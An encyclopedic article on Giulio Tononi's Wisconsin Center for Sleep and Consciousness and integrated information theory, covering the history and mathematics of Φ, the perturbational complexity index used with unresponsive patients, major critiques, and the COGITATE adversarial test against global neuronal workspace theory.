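# Giulio Tononi's Wisconsin Center for Sleep and Consciousness and integrated information theory

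## From sleep research to a theory of consciousness, 1990–2013

Integrated information theory (IIT) is an account of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. Giulio Tononi, an Italian psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the first version in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. Its central idea is that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole, not on what the system computes or how it behaves. Tononi and his co-authors conclude that conventional digital computers are not conscious, however intelligent the programs they run.

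Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is having any experience at all. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. A person who sees blue, feels pain or dreams is conscious in this sense, while the same person in dreamless sleep has little or no consciousness. Consciousness differs from intelligence and responsiveness, since a dreamer has experiences while lying still and without responding to anyone.

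Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs it. On this view, a computer that carried out the same computation as a waking brain would also have experience. Tononi rejects this, and much of the interest in IIT outside neuroscience comes from that rejection.

### The centre in Madison

Tononi's research group, the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, is in the psychiatry department of the university's medical school. He also directs a larger body, the Wisconsin Institute for Sleep and Consciousness. The institute's *Overview* gives 2017 as its founding year and describes a clinical sleep programme joined to a research group, with sleep specialists from several departments.

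Tononi trained in medicine and psychiatry at Pisa and earned a doctorate there on sleep regulation. From 1990 he worked at The Neurosciences Institute, first in New York and then in San Diego, and in 2001 he moved to Madison with Chiara Cirelli, a sleep researcher he had met in Pisa. Cirelli, now the centre's co-director, studies the genes and cells involved in sleep, largely in flies and rodents. Larissa Albantakis works on the mathematics of integrated information theory. Melanie Boly, a neurologist who also treats epilepsy, studies how people lose consciousness in sleep, anaesthesia, coma and seizures.

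The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Templeton World Charity Foundation have paid for consciousness work at the centre, according to the Wisconsin Medical Alumni Association's *Sleep Researchers Walking Conversations Help Foster Research Breakthroughs* (2017). The Templeton foundation also lists a grant for a project of Boly's on the loss of consciousness during sleep. The Tiny Blue Dot Foundation, a more recent backer, currently funds Tononi's consciousness research and has him on its advisory board, according to its page *Giulio Tononi, M.D., Ph.D*. In 2023 the institute and a neighbouring meditation research centre won up to $14 million in federal money for work on suicide prevention and well-being.

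The group's main idea about sleep is the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, which Tononi and Cirelli proposed in 2003. They argue that waking life, on balance, strengthens the brain's synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells affect one another. Stronger synapses use more energy and space and leave less room for new learning, so sleep weakens them again. To test this, the group spent four years on electron microscopy of mouse cortex. Researchers who did not know which mice had slept measured 6,920 synapses and found them 18 percent smaller on average after a few hours of sleep, as Smith (2018) reported in *To sleep, perchance to forget*, a university release that calls the result direct visual proof of the hypothesis. The result is good evidence that synapses shrink during sleep, but it is harder to show that sleep exists in order to shrink them. Critics object that sleep also strengthens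 some synapses, notably after learning. Cirelli told the Wisconsin Medical Alumni Association that the debate "is not settled".

Either IIT or this hypothesis could be right if the other were wrong. But Tononi's best puzzle about consciousness came from sleep. In deep sleep, cortical neurons fire about as often as in quiet wakefulness, yet experience fades, so the amount of brain activity cannot explain the difference.

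### From the dynamic core to a sufficient condition

Tononi's first answer was the dynamic core hypothesis, which he proposed in 1998 while working in San Diego with Gerald Edelman, the Nobel laureate who ran The Neurosciences Institute. They began with two features of every experience. An experience is integrated, because nobody can see the left half of a scene as one experience and the right half as another. It is also differentiated, because it is one of a vast number the person could have had instead. Tononi and Edelman proposed that the neural activity behind experience must have both features, and they used a mathematical measure of complexity that is high only when activity has both.

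The dynamic core hypothesis was a claim about what accompanies consciousness in brains. It did not specify what would be sufficient for consciousness, as Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory*, a sympathetic but critical review. A claim about what would be sufficient came six years later.

Tononi begins *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) by comparing a person with a photodiode. The person faces a blank screen and says "light" when it turns on and "dark" when it turns off. A photodiode wired to a beeper makes the same distinction, but presumably sees nothing. Tononi explains that the photodiode has only two possible states, so entering one yields one bit of information. The person who sees light gains far more information, because they rule out darkness and also every frame of every film that might have appeared on the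 screen.

A large repertoire is not enough for consciousness, though. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera, treated as a million on-off photodiodes, has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, and nobody believes that the camera is conscious. Its photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if its chip were cut into a million pieces. Cutting the connections within a brain, however, has disastrous effects. Tononi argues that when surgeons sever the main connection between the hemispheres, one subject of experience becomes two.

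He turned the contrast into a quantity, Φ (phi). Take a set of units S and divide it into two parts, A and B. Replace A's output with random noise, so that B receives every possible input from A, and measure how much B's states then depend on A's. The result is the effective information from A to B:

EI(A→B) = MI(A<sup>Hmax</sup>; B)

MI is mutual information, the number of bits that A and B share, and the superscript marks that A's output has maximum entropy. Since B cannot influence a noise source, whatever the two share must come from A's effect on B. Then do the same from B to A, and add:

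EI(A⇄B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Tononi repeats this calculation for every way of cutting S in two. To compare the cuts, he divides each EI value by the maximum entropy of whichever part has less of it, because a small part can carry little information and lopsided cuts would otherwise score low just because one part is small. Φ is the EI, before division, across the cut with the lowest divided value. For two on-off units that simply copy each other, one bit passes each way and Φ is 2 bits, while for the camera chip Φ is zero.

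A complex is a set with Φ above zero that is not part of a larger set with higher Φ, and Tononi identifies complexes with subjects of experience. Later versions of the theory tightened this definition and changed the meaning of Φ. In those versions, a network in which influence runs only one way has a Φ of zero, but it can still have a high Φ under the 2004 formula, which adds the influence in both directions. Tononi's example of four units in a chain, each driving the next, has a Φ of 10 bits under that formula.

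The paper's evidence is mostly known facts about the brain that the theory would explain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, yet damage to it barely affects consciousness. Tononi attributes this to patches of cerebellar cortex working almost independently of one another. He simulated a network of three densely connected modules with eight units each and got three small complexes of 20 bits each, while a network whose connections he had optimised for Φ reached 74 bits. The explanation is attractive because it does not depend on the number of neurons. But Tononi computed Φ only for toy networks and inferred that a real cortex would score high and a real cerebellum low.

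Near the end of the 2004 paper, Tononi makes the philosophical claim that experience is "one and the same thing" as a system's capacity to integrate information, and that it is a fundamental quantity like mass and charge. *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing*, a critical essay, describes a slide from the cautious wording of 2004, that consciousness "corresponds to" integrated information, to an unqualified "is" in Tononi's later papers. Most of the 2004 paper does use the cautious wording, but it also makes the identity claim.

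The theory implies that any system that integrates information has some degree of experience, whatever it is made of, so Tononi thought that engineers should be able to build conscious artefacts. Functionalists agree that the material doesn't matter, but they disagree with him about what does. For Tononi, a cerebellum can be computationally sophisticated and still contribute almost nothing to experience, because its causal organisation is wrong. He also predicted that a brain with every neuron silent but ready to respond would be conscious, perhaps of nothing going on. If someone instead blocked the synapses and forced each neuron to fire in an exact replay of a conscious brain's activity, he predicted that there would be no experience. A functionalist can accept the prediction about the replay, since a recording does not carry out the computation it records, but the prediction about the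 silent brain is harder to accept for anyone who thinks that consciousness is an activity of neurons.

Christof Koch became the theory's most prominent supporter. Since around 1990 he had worked with Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, on the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain events that go with particular experiences. Such work can identify the right neurons without explaining why those neurons and not others are involved, and IIT offered a general explanation. Koch argued for it in his 2012 memoir *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, and afterwards wrote several of the theory's main papers with Tononi. He was also more willing than most to accept its strangest consequence, that if integrated information is everywhere, then so is some consciousness. Also in 2012, Tononi published *Phi: A Voyage from the Brain to the Soul*, which presents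 the theory through a story about a journey by Galileo.

### Stimulate, record, compress

Nobody can calculate Φ for a living brain, since that would mean injecting noise into every part of it and testing every possible way of dividing it. The Wisconsin group looked for a cruder test that could still count against the theory. If consciousness requires the parts of the cortex to affect one another, a disturbance in one place should spread while a person is awake but not in deep sleep.

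Tononi and his colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a brief magnetic pulse from a coil held against the scalp induces a current in a patch of cortex underneath. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG) and show where the response goes. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and four colleagues published the first result as *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005). In people who were awake, a pulse to the premotor area produced a response after about 15 milliseconds, followed by a sequence of waves that travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep, the phase that includes deep sleep, the initial response was stronger, but it died out quickly and stayed where it began. Tononi told Devitt (2005), in *Researchers*, that the brain "breaks down into little islands".

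Distance alone turned out to be a poor measure. A stronger pulse during non-REM sleep does spread, but it sets off one large slow wave in which many regions do the same thing at once. That response is integrated without being differentiated, and a useful index had to mark it down. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, working with Massimini, Tononi and eight others, introduced one, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). The calculation has four steps:

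1. Stimulate one spot on the cortex repeatedly, record the EEG and average the first 300 milliseconds of the responses.
2. Estimate which cortical sources produced the signal, and fill in a grid of sources against time, with a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
3. Compress the grid with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods that shrink computer files. Repetitive patterns compress well and varied ones do not.
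4. Normalise the result by the grid's entropy, which depends on how much of it is active.

A response that stays local scores low because most of the grid is empty. A uniform wave also scores low, since the grid is full but repetitive. In one volunteer the index was 0.51 awake, 0.21 in non-REM sleep with the same pulse, and 0.23 in non-REM sleep with the stronger pulse that set off the slow wave. Across all 52 people in the study the values were these:

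| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, deep anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The most telling results came from the locked-in patients, who could communicate only through vertical eye movements but scored like healthy people who were awake. One sleeper scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, so the index does not simply track wakefulness or movement. The gap between conscious and unconscious scores was wide among healthy volunteers but narrow among patients, where the highest unconscious score was 0.31 and the lowest conscious score was 0.32. The patient groups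 were small, and Casali called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for a larger independent sample.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity (2016)* provided stronger support for the index. The researchers first benchmarked it on 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients able to communicate, who could report whether they had been conscious. They applied it to patients who could not report only after this step.

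*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reported on a separate group of 24 patients, using a cutoff from an earlier benchmark. Of 12 minimally conscious patients, 11 scored above the cutoff, a detection rate of 92 percent. With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 62 percent to nearly 100. Of 11 patients who were awake but showed no sign of awareness, 7 scored at or below the cutoff and 4 above. Those four may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them, and no one has an independent way to check.

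Low scores should be interpreted more cautiously than high ones. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that a pulse to badly damaged cortex may evoke no EEG response, so a patient can score low because of where the coil was placed.

PCI is the most useful thing to have come out of IIT so far, but Barrett and colleagues argue against counting its success as a success for the whole theory. The results fit the general idea, already proposed in 1998, that consciousness goes with integration and differentiation. They fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably also global neuronal workspace theory, a rival view on which a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Calculating PCI does not involve finding a weakest cut or identifying a complex. Even a very close correlation in human brains could not establish that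 integrated information is what experience is, or that it would be enough for experience in something that is not a brain.

### Dreams and the back of the cortex

PCI gives one number for a whole brain. To find out which part of the cortex matters for consciousness, the group returned to studying sleep, because the same person in the same sleep stage sometimes dreams and sometimes does not. Francesca Siclari, Tononi and colleagues repeatedly woke sleepers through the night, asked whether they had just been experiencing anything, and compared the high-density EEG recorded just before each awakening. This avoids a weakness of comparing sleep with waking or anaesthesia, since those states differ in much besides consciousness.

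In the study, published in 2017, the researchers found that reports of dreaming were associated with less slow-wave activity in a region at the back of the cortex, in both REM and non-REM sleep. They named this region the posterior hot zone. In a final experiment, they used the EEG to predict whether a sleeper would report a dream. They were right about the presence of a dream 92 percent of the time and about its absence 81 percent of the time, according to WisPolitics, a Wisconsin news site.

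Those rates are high for predictions about private experience, and they make it hard to dismiss dream reports as stories that people invent on waking. They are weaker evidence that the front of the cortex contributes nothing. Dreams are mostly visual, and dreamers seldom reflect or plan as they do when awake, so the front may have had less to contribute. Tononi's group regards the posterior hot zone as the likely seat of experience in general, while workspace theorists give the prefrontal cortex a central role.

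## How the theory defines and measures consciousness, 2014–2026

The experiments on sleepers and patients tested the broad idea that consciousness needs both integration and differentiation. IIT itself is far more exact. Version 2.0, the 2008 successor to the 2004 theory, measured how much a system's current state reveals about its previous one. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi introduced version 3.0, which also considered future states. They defined Φ as the distance between the whole system's full set of causes and effects and the set that remains after a cut.

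Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the version now in use in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023). They replaced the measure of information, added the overlaps between a system's causes and effects, and split the old Φ into two quantities. System integrated information, φs, now determines which set of units is conscious, and Φ measures how much consciousness that set has.

### Axioms and postulates

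Tononi starts from experience and reasons towards physics. An axiom, in his sense, is a property that every conceivable experience has and that nobody can coherently deny. Each axiom has a matching postulate about the physical system behind the experience. He uses "physical" narrowly, to mean able to affect other things and be affected by them, as an observer could find out by manipulating them.

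| Property | Axiom | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists. | The system's units must have causes and effects. |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for itself. | The system must have causes and effects within itself. |
| Information | Each experience is this specific one. | The system's current state must pick out a specific cause and a specific effect. |
| Integration | Each experience is a single whole. | The system must do so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. |
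| Exclusion | Each experience has definite limits. | One definite set of units must qualify, the set with the highest φs. |
| Composition | Each experience has a structure. | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap. |

Albantakis and colleagues give the example of someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience has limits, since it leaves out the wall behind the person's head. It also has a structure, since the body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. The group considered other possible axioms, including space, time and the sense of self, but rejected them because people can conceive of experiences without them.

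### From a network to Φ

The calculation starts with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each next state given each current state. These probabilities must come from setting the system to each state and seeing what follows, since correlations found by passive observation may not be causal. Units outside the system under study count as background.

The next task is to find the effect that the current state, s, specifies. For each possible next state, s′, the intrinsic information is:

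ii = p(s′ | s) × log<sub>2</sub> [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all the states the system could be in now. The logarithm is large when s makes s′ much more likely than average. The factor in front reduces the score when s could lead to many different outcomes. The s′ with the highest score is the system's effect, and a similar calculation over possible earlier states gives its cause. Scores are measured in ibits, or intrinsic bits.

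Then cut the system into parts in every possible way, replacing the signals across each cut with random noise. A cut may block signals in one direction only, so a part that sends signals to the rest but receives none cannot belong to the system. The loss from a cut θ is:

φ = p(s′ | s) × log<sub>2</sub> [ p(s′ | s) / p<sub>θ</sub>(s′ | s) ]

where p<sub>θ</sub> is the probability after the cut. For each cut, take the smaller of the losses on the cause side and the effect side. To compare cuts of different sizes, divide that loss by the number of connections the cut could affect. The cut with the lowest result is the weakest point, and the undivided loss there is φs.

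A complex is a set of units with a higher φs than any set that overlaps it, so identifying one requires repeating all these steps for every overlapping set. In principle, the search also covers units of every possible size, from molecules to brain regions, and time steps of every length.

Within the complex, a subset of units that has its own irreducible cause and effect forms a distinction. Distinctions form a relation when their causes or effects fall on the same units in the same states. The distinctions and relations together make up the cause-effect structure, which IIT holds is identical to the experience. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of the distinctions and relations.

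#### Two units by hand

If two units, A and B, each copy the other's last state, and A is on and B is off, the next state is certain to be A off and B on. Averaged over the four possible starting states, that outcome has a probability of 1/4, and the intrinsic information is log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits. The cause side gives the same figure.

If noise replaces the signal from B to A, A is equally likely to take either state next, and the probability of the effect falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both directions lowers it to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. The one-way and two-way cuts each lose 1 ibit per connection, so they tie. Under the 2023 rule for ties, the larger total loss counts, so the pair's φs is 2 ibits. The pair is a complex because neither unit affects its own next state, so neither alone has a φs as high as the pair's.

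Its Φ is 4 ibits, the sum of its distinctions and relations. A's cause is that B was on, and its effect is that B will be on, which makes one distinction of 1 ibit. B forms another in the same way. Each distinction's cause and effect involve the same unit in the same state, so each distinction also has a relation with itself, worth 1 more ibit. A and B together do nothing beyond what each does alone, so there is no third distinction.

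If each unit instead copies only itself, the next state is just as certain and the intrinsic information is still 2 ibits. But no signal passes between A and B, so cutting them apart loses nothing and φs is zero, which means they are two separate things.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system must also provide itself with alternative states, and that a perfectly deterministic system has none. Their revised φs cannot exceed −log<sub>2</sub> p(s′ | s), which is zero when the outcome is certain, so the first pair, which copy perfectly, now score zero. If each unit instead copies correctly nine times in ten, the 2023 formula gives about 1.4 ibits and the 2026 formula about 0.3.

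### Where one complex ends and another begins

In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues simulated, the whole network has a φs of 0.15 ibits, while a set of four of its units has 0.27 ibits. Under the exclusion postulate, the four-unit set is a complex and the whole network is not, so the whole has no experience, even though its six units work closely together. The remaining two units form a second complex with a low φs.

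A system can have a high φs but a low Φ. Six units in a one-way ring, each copying its neighbour with a little noise, have a φs of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65 ibits, because only single units form distinctions. In a lattice of six units with more varied connections, 27 subsets form distinctions, with over 1.5 million relations among them, and Φ is 11,452 ibits. The group believes the back of the cortex is built like such a lattice.

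Another network has three tightly coupled pairs with weak links between them. It breaks up into three small complexes, and Albantakis and colleagues compare it to the cerebellum. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) add that the small zones of the cerebellum pass signals mostly one way, which also prevents a large complex from forming.

The same logic applies to split brains. Once surgery leaves the whole cortex with a lower φs than each hemisphere, the hemispheres become two separate complexes. Since only the highest φs counts, the change should be abrupt even if a surgeon cut the fibres one at a time. As in 2004, these are inferences from anatomy, not measurements.

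### Why nobody can compute Φ for a brain

The group's free software for these calculations is PyPhi. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) report in *PyPhi* that the running time for version 3.0 of the theory grows in proportion to n × 53<sup>n</sup>, where n is the number of units. Each added unit multiplies the work by more than 50. On 32 processor cores, a ring of three units took about a second, five units took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. The practical limit was 10 to 12 units. For the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the formula gives a number with more than 500 digits.

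Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ is undefined for many systems, a problem that faster computers would not solve. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one, but in systems with memory the next state also depends on earlier ones. For example, a neuron that has just fired is harder to fire again, and a record of which neurons are firing now does not show which fired just before. IIT requires a comparison across every possible scale of description, so memory at a single scale is enough to leave Φ undefined. One attempted fix treats all histories as equally likely, but the resulting value does not always converge as the history gets longer.

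A defender could reply that memory appears only in coarse descriptions, since Mayner, Marshall and Tononi derive the probabilities for large units from those of the smallest ones. This reply works only if the finest description of a brain consists of discrete units without memory. Barrett and colleagues point out that fundamental physics uses continuous fields, and Albantakis and colleagues themselves list the assumption of discrete units among the ways IIT may turn out to be wrong.

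For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues object to calling PCI and other laboratory measures approximations to Φ. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's because both give definite answers and physicists can put a limit on the difference. PCI is only a proxy for Φ, as gross domestic product is for the standard of living. In simple simulated systems, different proxies for Φ often moved in opposite directions after the same change.

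Several alternative measures are easier to define or compute. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) lists ψ, which uses standard information theory to measure what a whole has beyond its separate parts. Φ* is the difference between the information that a system's past and present actually share and a hypothetical value. The paper also introduces Φ<sup>C</sup>, which is based on how far a system's activity can be compressed. The physicist Max Tegmark extended the idea to physics in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, where he asked which properties, including integration, would distinguish conscious matter from other matter.

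### The conscious grid

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the best-known objection to IIT in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. He accepted that integrated information might be necessary for consciousness but denied that it was sufficient. His example was a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, chosen so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. CD and DVD players use similar mathematics to correct errors. Using an older definition of Φ, he showed that the system's Φ is half its total information content. With about 10<sup>14</sup> numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. He argued that simple circuits with few connections per gate could have a similarly high Φ.

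Tononi accepted the conclusion and wrote in a 14-page reply that even a flat square grid of XOR gates (which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1) would be conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson estimated that the Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any given brain.

Tononi had a reason beyond consistency to accept this. He argued that the experience of a blank wall has a rich structure, because the viewer is aware of countless locations and the distances between them. The group has since developed this into a theory of why space feels extended. Grasso and colleagues describe visual space as made of "spots" that contain, overlap and merge with one another. In a grid of units with two-way links between neighbours, groups of adjacent units have causes and effects that overlap in the same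 pattern. Early visual cortex has grid-like connections, and the group takes them to be the source of spatial experience. It uses the same approach to explain the feeling of time passing, with one-way chains instead of grids. Tononi could hardly deny experience to an artificial grid without giving up this explanation of spatial experience.

Aaronson replied that clear cases fix what a word means, so a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice is broken, however elegant the theory behind it. He also pointed out that Tononi relied on common sense himself. Tononi counted it in IIT's favour that the theory implies the cerebellum is unconscious, but he refused to count the grid against it. The point about the cerebellum is a good one, because people who lose their cerebellum can report only on their own experience, and their reports do not show that the cerebellum had none.

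Barrett and colleagues offer a milder interpretation of the grid. In their view, an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, with no objects and no sense of time. They call this minimal consciousness despite the high Φ, and propose describing consciousness with several quantities, such as average Φ, its variation over time and the complexity of the structure.

That makes the grid less absurd, but it gives up the official meaning of Φ, which Albantakis and colleagues equate with the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the grid would have only one experience unless its state changed. The 2023 paper, by contrast, allows that a system stuck in one state could still be having an experience of "pure presence".

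The 2026 revision of φs may matter more. The revised formula gives the grid a φs of zero if its gates are perfectly deterministic and each gate counts as a unit. But the revision does not rule out a conscious grid, because real gates are slightly noisy, and Mayner, Marshall and Tononi allow larger units to gain alternative states from the many small-scale arrangements that make up each of their states.

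### In what sense the theory is panpsychist

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter and exists almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT implies a version of this view, though the theory does not assume it. Every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment, so complexes fill space without gaps or overlaps. Nearly all complexes are tiny and have almost no content. Tononi's group calls these tiny complexes "ontological dust".

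This differs from the idea that every object has a mind. A table is not conscious if its particles form separate complexes, and a crowd has no experience of its own if the complex in each person's brain has a higher φs than the crowd. Barrett and colleagues do not find this especially troubling and suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness". The name would make the claim sound less strange, but it would also add a threshold between proto-consciousness and consciousness that IIT does not contain.

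### Are the axioms self-evident?

Hardly anyone disputes that experience exists. The other axioms are more open to question. In 2018 the philosopher Tim Bayne argued that some are not self-evident and that others are not substantive enough to constrain a theory of consciousness. Exclusion is the weakest axiom. Even Barrett and colleagues, who find it reasonable, say it is not obvious from introspection. A person can tell that their experience has limits, but could not tell whether a smaller experience, made of part of the same content, existed alongside it.

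Exclusion may also conflict with intrinsicality, as the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019. Suppose someone strengthened the six-unit network's links to its two outer units until the whole network scored above 0.27. The four-unit complex would stop being conscious in its own right, although nothing inside it had changed. Barrett and colleagues answer that intrinsicality means only that experience does not depend on an outside observer's point of view, not that outside matter cannot affect it. Their answer removes the contradiction but gives "intrinsic" a weaker meaning than the word first suggests.

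Someone who accepts every axiom can still reject the postulates, because the step between them is not a proof. Albantakis and colleagues call it an "inference to a good explanation". They claim that their measure of information is the only one with certain properties they derive from the postulates, but they admit that other mathematical choices remain open, such as how to treat background units and ties. Aaronson asked in 2014 why Φ kept changing if the postulates determined it, and the 2026 change to φs is another reason to ask.

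Björn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf attacked the same step in a critique subtitled *A case of mistaken identity*. They argued that Φ measures how effectively information spreads across a network. Information also spreads effectively across power grids and gene-regulation networks, so a high Φ is no reason to think that a system is conscious. The axioms describe what experience is like for those who have it, which does not by itself show that everything with a matching causal structure has experience.

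In a 2013 review of Koch's memoir, the philosopher John Searle objected to explaining consciousness through information, arguing that information exists only relative to an observer. Tree rings, in his view, carry information about a tree's age only because someone can read them. He concluded that information presupposes consciousness and so cannot explain it. Koch and Tononi replied that Searle meant information in the ordinary sense, a message that someone sends or interprets. Integrated information, they said, depends on how a system's own state constrains its past and future, whether or not anyone observes it.

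Version 4.0 strengthens their reply by defining everything in terms of cause and effect. The numbers still depend on what counts as a unit and how long a time step lasts. Under IIT, the right choice is the one with the highest φs, so no observer has to make it. But nobody has carried out that search for a real physical system, and in every worked example so far a researcher has chosen the units.

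## Experimental tests and the charge of pseudoscience, 2016–2026

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, so most experiments on IIT have tested its claims about anatomy. In two reviews published in 2016 and 2017, Koch, Boly, Tononi and their co-authors argued that experience depends on the posterior hot zone at the back of the cortex and mostly does not need the front. People who have lost large parts of both frontal lobes still see, hear and feel pain. Surgeons who stimulate the back of the cortex often make patients see flashes or shapes, but stimulating the front seldom produces a specific experience. When people look at images without having to report what they see, much of the frontal activity disappears.

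Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau disputed this in 2017, arguing that the frontal damage in such patients is rarely complete on both sides and that sensitive recordings detect visual information in the prefrontal cortex even when subjects don't have to report anything.

The Wisconsin group favors the back of the brain as the site of consciousness because of its lattice-like wiring, although IIT's axioms do not mention the region. Much of the prefrontal cortex seems to consist of separate columns, which should give a low φs. Tononi's group accepts that a grid-like prefrontal region with strong links to the back could belong to the same complex.

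Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) gives the front of the brain a much larger role in consciousness than IIT does. Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist in Paris, and his colleagues developed it from an earlier proposal by the psychologist Bernard Baars. They hold that the brain processes most information unconsciously, in many specialised areas at once. Information becomes conscious when it triggers "ignition", a sudden surge of activity in a network of neurons with long-range connections, centred on the prefrontal cortex. The network then broadcasts the information to the systems for memory, speech and decision-making. Under IIT, conscious content needs no broadcast because it is already part of the cause-effect structure.

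### The COGITATE experiment

In 2018 supporters of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory began planning a joint test with neutral researchers, who called themselves the Cogitate Consortium. They chose an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree in advance on the design, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* four months before the consortium announced any results. The final paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* in April 2025 and reported on 256 participants. Tononi, Koch, Boly and Dehaene are among its authors, but only neutral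 teams collected and analysed the data.

The consortium used three recording methods to offset the weaknesses of each. It scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where blood flow changes but is slow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields by the millisecond but locates their sources less precisely. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

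Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images faced left, right or forwards. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. When those were the targets, the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity linked to seeing an image from activity linked to using it for the task.

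| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer program read from brain activity what the person sees? | Best at the back, with no gain from adding the front | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the image is visible | In the prefrontal cortex, one burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes |
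| Which areas synchronise? | Areas selective for faces or objects with early visual cortex, throughout | The same selective areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

The program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 percent accuracy using data from posterior electrodes, for roughly as long as the image was visible. Its accuracy with prefrontal electrodes was about 70 percent, for a few tenths of a second. Both theories had predicted that category could be decoded. The program could decode which way a face was pointing only from posterior data, with one exception. Its accuracy with prefrontal MEG data was 35 percent, where chance is 33 percent, and that signal may have leaked from posterior areas. Adding prefrontal data never improved accuracy. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts at most some of what people see. IIT's supporters had not considered the result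 an important test of their theory, which distinguishes what an outside observer can decode from what a system specifies for itself.

IIT also narrowly passed the duration test. Activity lasted as long as the image at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes, and at only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes. The rules were lenient, since one sustained feature was enough for a pass. Information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second, though the face stayed on the screen unchanged.

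GNWT failed that test. When an image appeared, 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the beginning and the end of the image. The analysis could detect this pattern, because it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. An image's disappearance changes what a person experiences, so the workspace should have registered it. A defender of GNWT could say that people paid little attention to the disappearance, which did not matter for the task. That would save the theory by giving up a prediction its own supporters had approved.

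Ferrante and colleagues call the result on synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT. If a person sees a face with a certain outline in a certain place, the theory requires the neurons for "face" to be causally bound to those for outline and place. Its supporters expected the two groups of neurons to fire in a shared, fast gamma rhythm for as long as the person saw the face. The consortium found synchrony only at lower frequencies and for less than 0.75 seconds, and the brain's initial reaction to the image explained most of it. The agreed measure also showed no synchrony with the prefrontal cortex in the window GNWT predicted. A second measure, which the team added later, did show that synchrony, but it again showed only brief links to early visual cortex.

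Tononi's side blamed the lack of sustained gamma synchrony on sparse electrode coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The complaint is partly justified, because the electrode data were only weak evidence that the synchrony was absent. Depending on the comparison, they were 1.15 to 4.9 times as likely if it was absent as if it was present. But MEG did not depend on where surgeons had placed electrodes, and it showed no sustained gamma synchrony either. Tononi's side objected that the MEG analysis mixed active areas with inactive ones. It also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, which is a new prediction that needs its own test.

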